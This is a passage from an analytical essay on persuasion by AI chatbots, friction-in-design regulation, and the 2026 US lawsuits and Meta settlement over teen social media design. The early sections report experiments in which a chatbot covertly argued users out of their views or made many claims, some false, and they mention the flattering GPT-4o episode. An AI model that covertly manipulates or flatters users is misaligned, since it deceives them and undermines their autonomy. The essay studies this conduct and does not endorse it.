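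The hidden chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so its small effect could mean that its arguments were weak or that it rarely got to make them. The political scientist John Zaller distinguished receiving a message from accepting it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to chatbots. Suppose an open conversation moves people by 21 points but only 5 percent of users would ever agree to one. The average effect on all users would then be 21 × 0.05, or about 1 point, the same as eight weeks of hidden argument. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect was still fresh, and most of it would probably fade.

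Other experiments suggest that hiding the intention to persuade adds little. When researchers told people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, the AI still reduced their belief by 9.1 points out of 100, and *Just the Facts* (2026) reports no detectable loss from the warning. The AI's facts mattered far more, since without them it reduced belief by only 3.8 points. A persuader with good evidence therefore has little reason to hide its intention, at least if people are willing to listen.

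The evidence is less clear when nobody tells a model to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect on political opinions, but that telling the model to argue for one side did. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions shifted in voice conversations even without such an instruction. If that result holds up, a company could influence its users unintentionally, through whatever slant its model picked up in training.

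Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that strong laboratory results haven't carried over outside the lab. If AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, campaigns and intelligence agencies would have good reason to use it, and the effects should be visible. This is a fair challenge, but the lack of visible effects is weak evidence, because successful operators keep quiet and many things affect an election at once.

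### What short trials can't detect

Most of these trials lasted between a few minutes and three months, but people use feeds and chatbots for years. Whether a small effect matters in the long run depends on how much of it lasts from one exposure to the next. As an invented example, if each week on a feed moved someone's opinion by 0.2 points, the shift would reach about 10 points in a year if she kept all of it, but would never exceed 0.2 points if it faded completely before the next week.

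| Share kept each week | After 1 week | After 8 weeks | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 points | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 1.5 | 18.5 |

If she keeps half, the effect never exceeds 0.4 points, but if she keeps 99 percent, it grows into a large change of opinion. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart in an eight-week trial. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone produces a typical error of about 2.2 points on a yes-or-no question, so neither an effect of 0.4 points nor one of 1.5 would stand out. Asking everyone the same question beforehand makes the estimate more precise, but not enough to show what happens over five years.

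The persuasive effect of a single chatbot conversation fades, which suggests a limit to how much repeated conversations could add. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after one month, and Hackenburg and colleagues later found about 14 percent remaining after 5 to 10 months. If a monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points and she kept 40 percent from one month to the next, the effect would level off at about 17 points (10 ÷ 0.6). But nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up in this way. People may get bored with the argument, or they may defend the new opinion to their friends and become more attached to it. By contrast, the accounts that people followed on X keep supplying new posts after the original exposure has ended.

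A longer trial still wouldn't detect changes that affect everyone. Suppose ranked feeds reward outrage, so politicians and newspapers produce more of it, and everyone becomes 5 points more hostile to the other party. Suppose also that using a ranked feed oneself adds 1 point. An experiment that gives half its participants a chronological feed will find a difference of only 1 point, because the 5-point rise affects both halves. To measure the 5-point rise, researchers would have to compare whole towns or countries, which also differ in many other ways.

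This problem can also make effects look too large. In an experiment, only one side gets the persuasive chatbot, but in a real campaign both sides could use one, and the effects could largely cancel out. A conversation with a chatbot might also replace an hour of partisan television that would have changed the same person's views just as much.

### Hidden steering and open persuasion

The experiments so far give little support to the idea that influence is most powerful when people can't see it, which critics who describe digital design as control often assume. Eight weeks of covert argument had much less effect than one open conversation, and the hidden reordering of feeds on X moved feelings by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Both interventions count as covert under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation, but it would be an exaggeration to say that either put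 anyone's opinions under somebody else's control.

Covert influence does reach more people. Few people want to spend 15 minutes arguing about economic policy with a chatbot, whereas a ranked feed reaches everyone who opens it. A small shift across all its users can matter if it goes in one direction, as it did on X in 2023. A change of a few points on a contested issue could affect a close vote if it lasted until people voted. The hidden chatbot pushed each participant away from her existing view, so if a company did this across an evenly split country, most of the changes would cancel out.

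Open persuasion is harder to call control. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. In principle, someone who changes her mind after a good argument has exercised her judgment. But she can't inspect many of the reasons if she gets 37 claims in 14 minutes and can't tell which are false. Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence. An AI comes close to this if its operator has told it to win and it makes whatever claims work, even if it announces what it is doing.

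These effects also matter for domination, which depends on what an operator could do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if all sides had access to the most persuasive models, the companies that build them could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A company could do this without hiding anything from voters. If a voter asked its chatbot about a referendum, the chatbot could make the best case for one side and decline to make the case for the other.

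## Which freedoms are at stake, and can added friction protect them?

A voter who distrusts a chatbot can easily close it and read a newspaper while the chatbot is one app among many. That becomes much harder once similar systems run her office, her car and her child's school. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger defend two freedoms they think people would need in such a world.

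### Two freedoms, each with two sides

The *freedom to be off* is freedom from programming, conditioning and control engineered by others. "Off" means "not always on", so a person needs some time and space away from systems that do this, but not a life without them. The other is freedom from *engineered determinism*, in which the built environment makes people fully predictable and programmable.

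A person can have one of these freedoms without the other. A student who has to wear a tracker day and night isn't free to be off, even if it only counts her steps and she remains unpredictable. Someone else may be able to switch off her phone at any time but never want to, because years of using it have shaped what she wants.

Each freedom has a negative and a positive side, a distinction Frischmann and Selinger take from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles and interference, while positive liberty is the ability to take control of one's life and pursue one's own purposes. Frischmann and Selinger don't work through the four combinations, but the Fitbit course at Oral Roberts University suggests what each might involve.

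| Freedom | Negative side | Positive side |
|---|---|---|
| To be off | Nobody makes the student wear the band or lowers her grade for refusing | She has a workable alternative, such as a journal |
| From engineered determinism | The band, the grade and the default don't settle what she will do | She has the time and skill to decide how and why she exercises |

The positive sides require more of other people, since somebody has to provide the journal and read it. Frischmann considers techno-social engineering inevitable, so in his view nobody could be free of all of it. The two writers therefore ask for "degrees of freedom engineered into our lived-in environments". An off switch is also engineered, and someone has to decide where to put it.

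### A machine without a plug

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make anyone feel she was living as a great novelist, a saint or a rock star. She would feel blissful and forget that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people care about more than how their lives feel.

Critics reply that people may refuse the machine only because they prefer what they know or doubt that it would work. Frischmann and Selinger therefore change the offer so that life on the machine would feel exactly like life off it. Someone who cares only about experience should then be willing to let a coin flip decide. Frischmann and Selinger expect most people to refuse, and think this is because people value free will.

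They then reverse the case, so that a person learns she is already on the machine and may leave for an identical life outside. They accept that most people would stay, and suggest this is because people don't believe the story and bet on the freedom they already seem to have. But a preference for the familiar explains both answers, so the thought experiment is weaker evidence for the value of free will than they suggest.

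In Frischmann and Selinger's own version, *Experience Machine n.0*, large companies, probably with help from governments, gradually connect homes, offices, vehicles and streets until sensors and automated systems surround everyone. The system gives each person as much happiness as possible at the lowest social cost. It has no plug, and no single step looks like plugging in. A family buys a thermostat that learns its routine, then lets software plan its journeys, then lets a shop choose its groceries. Frischmann and Selinger note that Amazon drew headlines in 2014 for a patent on "anticipatory" shipping, which means sending goods before customers order them.

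Each step saves people the effort of finding their way, making decisions, learning or dealing with one another. The system also shapes their tastes, since people who expect little take fewer resources to satisfy. If refined pleasures proved worth the extra resources, the result would instead be a world of "happy sages". Frischmann and Selinger think this makes no difference, because the system would still determine what sort of people it produced.

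Nozick asked what a person would choose for herself, whereas Experience Machine n.0 concerns what anyone may build for everyone else, including people not yet born. Frischmann and Selinger expected even a committed hedonist to hesitate before imposing such a life on others. When they asked the philosopher Peter Singer, he replied after some thought that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, "would be a greater value than democracy".

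They print Singer's answer but don't really rebut it. They admit that the choice would be hard if the only alternative were the world as it is, with all its misery, and say that people can build something better than either. That may well be true, but it avoids the choice that makes his answer attractive.

### From pluralism to limits on building

People reasonably disagree about how to live. Some care most about pleasure and others about faith, achievement or family. The argument for limits is that a society committed to *pluralism* has to leave room for these different aims. An environment that maximised happiness and was almost impossible to leave would impose one aim on everyone, much as a government imposes a state religion. Pluralists should therefore limit which environments anyone may build, even if those environments would make people happy.

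Frischmann and Selinger don't think a majority vote for the machine would justify it. They argue that a vote deserves respect only if the voters can think and choose for themselves, and that if they can, they would be wrong to deny later generations the same ability. This is a good argument against an irreversible choice, but a much weaker one against buying a smart speaker, which one's children can throw away.

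One objection is that self-direction is only one ideal. A nun who vows obedience may think that a good life contains fewer choices. Frischmann and Selinger cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that cultures share some core ideals, but also say that popularity doesn't make an ideal worth preserving. The nun still chose her vows and lives alongside people who chose differently. A pluralist can make the more modest claim that this arrangement is worth protecting, without ranking her life below theirs.

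Other people just want life to take less effort. In his foreword to Frischmann and Selinger's book, the writer Nicholas Carr warns that people who hand tasks to computers risk losing "personal agency" and the fulfilment of acting with skill. But few people find comparing insurance policies fulfilling, and someone who can't use her hands may gain a good deal of agency from a voice assistant that opens the door.

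An off switch lets people who like a service leave it on, but keeping the alternative available still places a burden on others. A shop that keeps taking cash for customers who dislike tracked payments passes the expense on to everyone, and a network of self-driving cars may work best if no human drivers are on the road. Pluralism is a reason to keep alternatives open, but it doesn't settle how much of the burden other people should bear.

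### Speed bumps for contracts

Most of the remedies involve *friction*, meaning a delay, prompt or extra step that slows an action and gives the user a chance to reflect. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, compare it to a speed bump. A driver can cross the bump quickly, but doing so is uncomfortable, so she usually slows down, which makes the street safer for pedestrians. They treat friction as a tool rather than a goal, since nobody wants bumps on every road. They would judge each measure by what slows people down, how people respond, how the design works, what it is for, when it applies and who controls it.

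Frischmann and Selinger suggest that courts should refuse to enforce an online contract unless there is evidence that the customer thought about its most important terms. A designer could show three of these terms, wait a few seconds and then ask a question about them. Someone who clicked automatically would get stuck. The older method of making people scroll to the bottom before they can agree doesn't show whether they thought about the terms.

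If a person accepted 100 contracts a year and each question took 30 seconds, the questions would take her 50 minutes a year, or about 83 million hours for 100 million people. Frischmann and Benesch reply that critics should measure this time and compare it with the benefits, instead of assuming that any delay is wasteful. It would still make sense to reserve the questions for contracts with serious consequences.

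A bigger problem is that customers still couldn't negotiate. If a company's customers had all passed a quiz on a harsh term, the company would have better evidence that they consented to it, and a court might become more willing to enforce it. Frischmann returned to the subject with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (2025). According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they use design to rethink what counts as assent, rather than relying only on changes in legal doctrine or legislation.

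### Gaps between connected systems

Friction can also keep systems apart. In *Governance Seams*, Frischmann and Ohm (2023) define a *governance seam* as a boundary or interface where friction makes it possible to set and enforce rules. Their simplest example is anonymous marking. A registrar gives each student a number, professors mark the numbered papers, and only the registrar can match numbers to names. Keeping the names separate takes extra work, but the marking wouldn't be anonymous without it. Unlike a speed bump, which acts on drivers directly, this seam gives the registrar a point at which to set and enforce rules.

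New technology can gradually remove seams without anyone noticing. When a school sends a laptop home with a pupil, it also brings the school's settings and the supplier's commercial aims into the home. If parents want no screens after dinner, their rule now conflicts with homework. Frischmann and Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, consider this a harm even if no private data is leaked, because the family has lost some authority over its own home. They think regulators could protect an existing seam, restore one that companies have removed, or create a new one.

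Frischmann and Selinger's book proposed that, by default, designers of smart homes shouldn't connect household devices to anything outside the home and should make them only as smart as their task requires. Frischmann and Ohm develop this into a rule that smart devices may not send data about activity inside a home to anyone outside it, with narrow exceptions. A resident could still message a friend or turn on the heating from work. A company that wanted other data would have to ask each time, without using dark patterns. A thermostat would therefore have to learn a family's routine on the device itself, not on the company's servers.

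This would give people a good deal of freedom to be off at home, though they would lose some useful services. A seam also gives power to whoever controls it. Frischmann and Ohm acknowledge that a home's privacy can let its most powerful member control the others, and a camera that shares nothing with its manufacturer can still help a jealous husband watch his wife. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends governance seams for a different purpose, to help regulators oversee networked systems.

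### Why compare friction with a ban on megaphones?

*Friction-in-design regulation* means laws that require such friction, or results that designers can best achieve with it. In the United States, companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment by arguing that a platform's design is a form of speech. Courts strike down almost all laws that restrict speech because of its content, but they are more lenient about rules on the time, place and manner of speech. For example, a city can ban megaphones in the middle of the night, regardless of what people say through them.

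In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York rule that public concerts had to use the city's sound system and technician, which kept the volume down. Such a rule must have a justification unrelated to content, be narrowly tailored to a significant public interest, and leave people other ways to communicate. Frischmann and Benesch argue that much mandatory friction could pass this test. For example, a law that slowed down any message already forwarded five times need not depend on content, because an app can count forwards without examining the message.

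A law that slowed only posts about elections, or one that required warnings on sensitive videos, would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court took a strict view of content-based rules in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). It ruled against a town that restricted signs giving directions to events more tightly than political signs, even though the town cited appearance and traffic safety. Lawmakers therefore have to choose fairly crude triggers for friction, even when the harm they worry about comes from particular content.

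Frischmann and Benesch test the limits of their idea by imagining a five-second delay on all internet traffic crossing the American border. They expect it would be hard to defend in court, partly because the government would have to explain why it chose five seconds rather than two. The law professor Ellen Goodman doubted that even a Senate bill's content-neutral measures, including screen-time alerts and prompts before sharing, would survive a legal challenge.

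The comparison works best for friction that protects other people. A megaphone wakes the neighbours, and a false rumour can get someone killed. But a person who scrolls until three in the morning mostly harms herself, and she is a willing audience, at least at the time. The argument therefore supports limits on forwarding better than it supports a ban on infinite scroll, though Frischmann and Benesch suggest that such a ban could also count as a restriction on manner.

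### Do delays and prompts work?

The app *one sec* makes people wait and take a breath before a chosen app opens, and then asks whether they still want to open it. In the best-known study of such delays, *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 users for six weeks. People backed out 36 percent of the time. By the sixth week they also tried to open the chosen apps 37 percent less often than in the first, which suggests that the delay had weakened the habit as well as interrupting it.

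The volunteers had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no control group. In a separate experiment with 500 people, the option to back out mattered most, and the delay also helped. A message encouraging people to reflect seemed to add little. Friction may therefore work more by giving people a chance to back out than by making them think.

Six weeks is also too short to show whether people stop noticing the delay, though Allcott and colleagues' time limits kept most of their effect for 12 weeks. In both studies people could choose their own restrictions, so neither shows what would happen if a law imposed the same friction on everyone.

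More controlled trials have tested prompts shown before sharing. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand combined 20 experiments with 26,863 participants in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022). Getting people to think about accuracy, for instance by asking them to rate one headline, reduced their intention to share false headlines by about 10 percent relative to the control group. These experiments measured intentions rather than actual sharing, but an earlier field experiment on Twitter found that a single message about accuracy improved the quality of the news people shared over the next day. It provides little evidence about whether such messages still work after people have seen them many times.

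*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked people to reconsider before posting something offensive. People cancelled 9 percent of these posts and revised 22 percent. Those who received the prompts posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than the control group, partly because they wrote fewer such posts later, which is some evidence of a lasting effect. But the prompt appeared only when software classified a post as offensive, so an American law could hardly require it.

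Even a small effect can matter when posts spread from person to person. Suppose each person who shares a post leads an average of 1.2 others to share it. In the 20th round, one original post leads to about 38 new shares (1.2^20). If a prompt stops one share in ten, the average falls to 1.08 and the number of new shares in that round falls to about 5 (1.08^20). A delay that didn't stop anyone from sharing would slow the spread but wouldn't reduce the total.

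WhatsApp used this principle after false rumours of child kidnapping led to lynchings in India in 2017 and 2018. It limited forwarding and later tightened the rules, so that users can pass on a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time. The company reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70 percent. This figure doesn't show how many of the messages were false or whether violence declined. *Fact and Friction* (Ohm, Gordon-Tapiero and Ramaswami, 2023) confirmed many of WhatsApp's claims about how the limits work but also found many ways round them.

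Friction can also slow people down without making them more thoughtful. Before the 2020 American election, Twitter encouraged users to add a comment when they reposted something. It reported that sharing fell by 20 percent overall, but that many of the added comments were a single word of agreement. Twitter soon dropped the change.

### Who bears the cost?

Friction slows most people down only a little, but it denies some people access altogether. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, can shut out people with visual or cognitive disabilities. A quiz before every contract could do the same unless designers offered other ways to answer. People also learn to dismiss frequent warnings. Frischmann and Benesch suggest showing warnings at random intervals to avoid this, though they regard the idea as a question for research.

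Compulsory friction is also paternalistic when it protects people from their own choices. Frischmann and Benesch credit the law professor Mark Lemley with one answer, which is to distinguish barriers that stop an activity from delays that still let people act on a considered decision. A ten-second wait doesn't prevent anyone from opening Instagram, but it still imposes one group's view of how to spend an evening on people who had thought about it and chosen to scroll. A law that required platforms to offer the delay but let users turn it off would avoid most of this objection, though it would probably help fewer people than a compulsory delay.

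Companies already use friction against their users, for example by making them cancel subscriptions by phone. In 2021, Frischmann described another example, the iPhone's main location setting. One tap turned tracking on, but turning it off took a tap, a warning and another tap on red text. The design hid nothing, so it might not count as a dark pattern, but it clearly favoured tracking. Apple has since added prompts that let people decide for each app. Frischmann and Benesch suggest that regulators could require neutral colours and make companies ask users to choose instead of setting a default. That seems easier to defend than adding friction everywhere, because it leaves the decision to the user and makes both answers equally easy.

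### What AI developers promise

Frischmann and Ohm treat ChatGPT's interface as a governance seam because OpenAI can refuse requests there and fix problems for every user at once. They contrast this with Meta's LLaMA model, whose use nobody could easily govern after its weights leaked in 2023. But the seam gives OpenAI, not users, control, as the episode with the flattering GPT-4o showed.

What users get here therefore depends largely on the developer's own rules. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The announcement of a reorganised version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), lists human agency as one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation: within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value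 and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it.

Instructions are a less reliable sign of what a user wants when they come from habit. For the Turkish pupils who simply asked their chatbot for the answers, a model that respected their agency might have offered a hint first, but an adult who wants a quick answer could reasonably find a hint patronising.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to encourage engagement or dependence that isn't in the user's interest. This standard is close to what Frischmann and Selinger want, because it is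 based on the user's own considered view, but a model has to guess that view from a conversation.

OpenAI has also added some friction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it announced break reminders during long sessions and said it didn't measure success by time spent. Users can't enforce any of these promises, and keeping them may make a chatbot less popular, since people gave above-average ratings to the risky conversations Sharma and colleagues found.

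## When do American courts and states hold platforms responsible for design?

Users can't enforce a company's promises about its feed or chatbot, but they can sue if they think its product has harmed them. In the United States, such suits rarely got far until recently. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, websites aren't legally responsible for what their users post. Someone defamed in a YouTube video, for example, can sue the person who made it but not YouTube. Judges could therefore dismiss many complaints about social media before a jury heard any evidence.

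Lawyers have got round this by suing over a service's design instead of the posts on it. An early success was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Parents of young people who died in a high-speed crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case go ahead because Snap had built the filter itself and could have made it safer without changing anything a user posted.

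This argument is harder to apply to a feed. The speed filter could cause a crash even if nobody posted the picture, but infinite scroll has no effect without posts to scroll through.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted the design argument in a case against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), her lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino" and blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. She testified that she used to run to the bathroom at school to check her likes and had developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

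Jurors also saw internal Meta documents. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens," although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. One answer, suggested by Allcott and colleagues' work on time limits, is that many people use these apps more than they want to.

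The jury found that both companies had been negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care, and that they had failed to warn users about the risks. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70 percent of the total, or $4.2 million. Meta's share of the punitive damages was $2.1 million and YouTube's was $900,000, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

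Meta and Google argued that Kaley was unwell for other reasons. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jury only had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor", not whether they were the only cause or even the main one. Both abuse at home and compulsive use of Instagram could be substantial factors in the same depression.

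That is a sensible test, but nobody can apply it very precisely. Experiments on app use compare groups of people, so they cannot show how one person would have grown up without the app. The jurors had to rely on testimony and documents, so their verdict is weak evidence of how much these features harm teenagers in general.

In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeal matters far more than the $6 million because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and Section 230 could block many of them if the appeal court reads it more broadly than Kuhl did.

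### What the states argued

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of Instagram and Facebook. The case concerned adults who preyed on children on those platforms. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to a claim that a company misled consumers, because the company's statements about the safety of its platforms are its own words. A judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta followed in New Mexico in August, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

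In 2023, 29 states together sued Meta in federal court. They claimed the company had deceived the public about the risks, used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In a 2024 order published by FindLaw, the court threw out part of the case but let much of the consumer protection claim go ahead. Meta tried to appeal on Section 230 grounds, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had no jurisdiction at that stage, so it didn't decide whether the law protects these designs.

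In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial, finding factual disputes about both deception and harmful design, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The trial of four states' claims began on 18 August. A week later, the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide he had co-authored on dealing with regulators, which read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that he didn't remember writing it. The two sides presented a settlement the next morning.

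### What Meta agreed to change

Gonzalez Rogers received and approved the agreement on 26 August. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Florida and New Mexico refused to join, and Texas made its own agreement.

By New Jersey's figures, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the exhibits and reached almost the same totals. Meta's own figure of $18 billion appears to include the agreement with Texas. The payments average at most about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

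The changes to Instagram and Facebook apply to users aged 13 to 17.

| Feature | What Meta must do now | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app, and still two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Notifications | Off from 10pm to 7am and during school hours | No change |
| Like counts | Hidden | No change |
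| Feed | Option of a chronological feed from friends and followed accounts | No change |
| Autoplay | Option to switch it off | No change |

A parent can loosen the daily limit and the night block, but a teenager can't do so alone. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, but Meta may not suggest them as an alternative when a teenager reaches the limit.

Some of the terms are close to what Frischmann and Benesch recommend. Every 90 days, Meta has to offer teenagers the chronological feed without preselecting either answer. Teenagers can turn these reminders off. Meta must also interrupt them with a pause after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. An independent auditor will receive data on how well the pauses work, which could show whether teenagers learn to ignore them. Meta had until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the feed option, so evidence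 of their effects will take a while to arrive.

### Why the terms depend on rivals

Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. If only Instagram cuts her off after two hours, she can spend the third hour on TikTok. Her total stays at four hours, and the only difference is that Meta shows her fewer advertisements. If both apps cut her off after an hour, her total falls to two. This resembles the techno-social dilemma, except that companies are stuck as well as users.

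The stricter limits in the table take effect only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits and similar age checks. They could do so under an agreement, under a law, or voluntarily with an auditor's certificate. The stricter limits can then run until the ten-year agreement ends. Unless all three companies accept, Meta's daily limit and night block last only five years.

About $5 billion of the states' money depends on the same condition and on the larger rivals also making payments, so the states have a financial reason to press TikTok and YouTube. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that Meta would benefit too, because equal restrictions would reduce its competitive disadvantage. He thinks the rivals may prefer to pay and change their designs now rather than face lawsuits later.

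This arrangement might solve the collective problem, but it gives public officials an odd financial incentive to pursue Meta's competitors. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) says she has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. If an attorney general now sues TikTok, voters can't easily tell whether the suit is a response to a harmful feature or an attempt to collect money from Meta.

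About a month after Meta settled, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million and product changes that look similar to Meta's. It promised another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. This is some movement towards common rules, but Gonzalez Rogers had good reason to ask how likely the full condition was to be met, since none of Meta's rivals was a party to its case.

### Who ends up in control?

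The digital civil liberties group EFF (2026) accepts that time limits, pauses and chronological feeds are useful. It objects that the settlement imposes many of these restrictions on teenagers instead of letting people of any age choose them. To loosen the defaults, a teenager has to link her account to a parent's, which shows the parent the usernames of her contacts and of anyone who messages her. The parent also takes over control of autoplay and the type of feed.

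Many families will find this reasonable, but it assumes that parents are available and act in the child's interest. Gonzalez Rogers raised the problem of parents who are unwilling or unable to supervise an account. In the Los Angeles case, the plaintiff's records indicated abuse at home.

The agreement also burdens adults, because Meta must estimate the age of every user in the states that settled. If new users haven't gone through an age check after 14 days, Meta must treat them largely as teenagers, whatever age they give. Within a year, any commercial age check that Meta uses must wrongly classify no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. EFF points out that the agreement sets no limit on how many adults are wrongly classified as minors, though adults can appeal. Meta could therefore meet the targets by treating more young-looking adults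 as minors.

EPIC, a privacy group, has nearly the opposite complaint, that the settlement changes too little. Teenagers still get the ranked feed unless they or a parent switch it off, and Meta can keep using data about their behaviour to make it more engaging. EPIC would rather limit the data companies may use to shape anyone's feed, so that by default the feed reflects only the preferences the user has expressed. That would affect feedback steering much more directly than a time limit does, because under the settlement Meta can still measure what keeps a teenager watching and use the results to choose what she sees during her two hours.

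### Is ranking a form of speech?

The First Amendment raises a more basic objection to suing over design. A newspaper's choice of front-page stories is protected speech, and platforms argue that ordering a feed is a similar editorial decision. Mike Masnick defends a version of this view in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), though he relies mostly on Section 230. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted, he argues, so these features matter only because of the content they deliver. He also concludes that calling them "design" makes Section 230 irrelevant for small websites as well as for Meta.

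The example shows that design can't cause this harm without content, but design may still make a difference. A carmaker is responsible for the brakes even though the car can't crash without fuel. Researchers can also test a feature's effect by changing it while keeping the content the same. When Schaffner and colleagues switched off autoplay on Netflix, people watched less of the same catalogue.

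Masnick's objection is much stronger when the feature is ranking, because ranking determines which content users see. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the line between design choices and decisions about publishing other people's content "illusory". That seems right for ranking but not for notifications sent at three in the morning.

The leading Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own content standards to decide what appears in a feed. It expressly left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave, without any such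 standards.

X's feed is somewhere in between. It ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which sounds like a response to behaviour. But X's staff chose the weights, and a heavy penalty for posts that people are likely to report could express a view about what belongs on the site. A company that chose its weights only to increase viewing time would find it harder to claim it was expressing anything. Evidence that a design is feedback steering could therefore also weaken its protection as speech.

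If platforms convince courts that their recommendations are their own speech, they could lose their other defence, Section 230, which protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting the challenge. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, relied on *Moody* to conclude that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't block the claim. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit instead treated recommending posts as part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects.

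State legislatures have tried to regulate feeds directly. California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects posts using data about the user. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the rule on feeds. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works, so NetChoice couldn't defeat the rule for every company at once. But the court blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because that rule restricted a particular kind of content and California had less restrictive options.

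Less than a year later, Meta agreed in its settlement to hide like counts from teenagers in California and the other participating states. Calvert's list of criticisms of the agreement includes the objection that states obtained through negotiation some terms that they couldn't constitutionally have imposed by law. A company may give up its own defences to end a lawsuit, and Meta had good advice, but the users whose feeds the agreement affects took no part in the negotiations. EFF also fears that an attorney general could use the content rules to press Meta to hide posts about sexual health from teenagers, and that Meta would no longer have its First Amendment defence.

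### How far the law treats design as control

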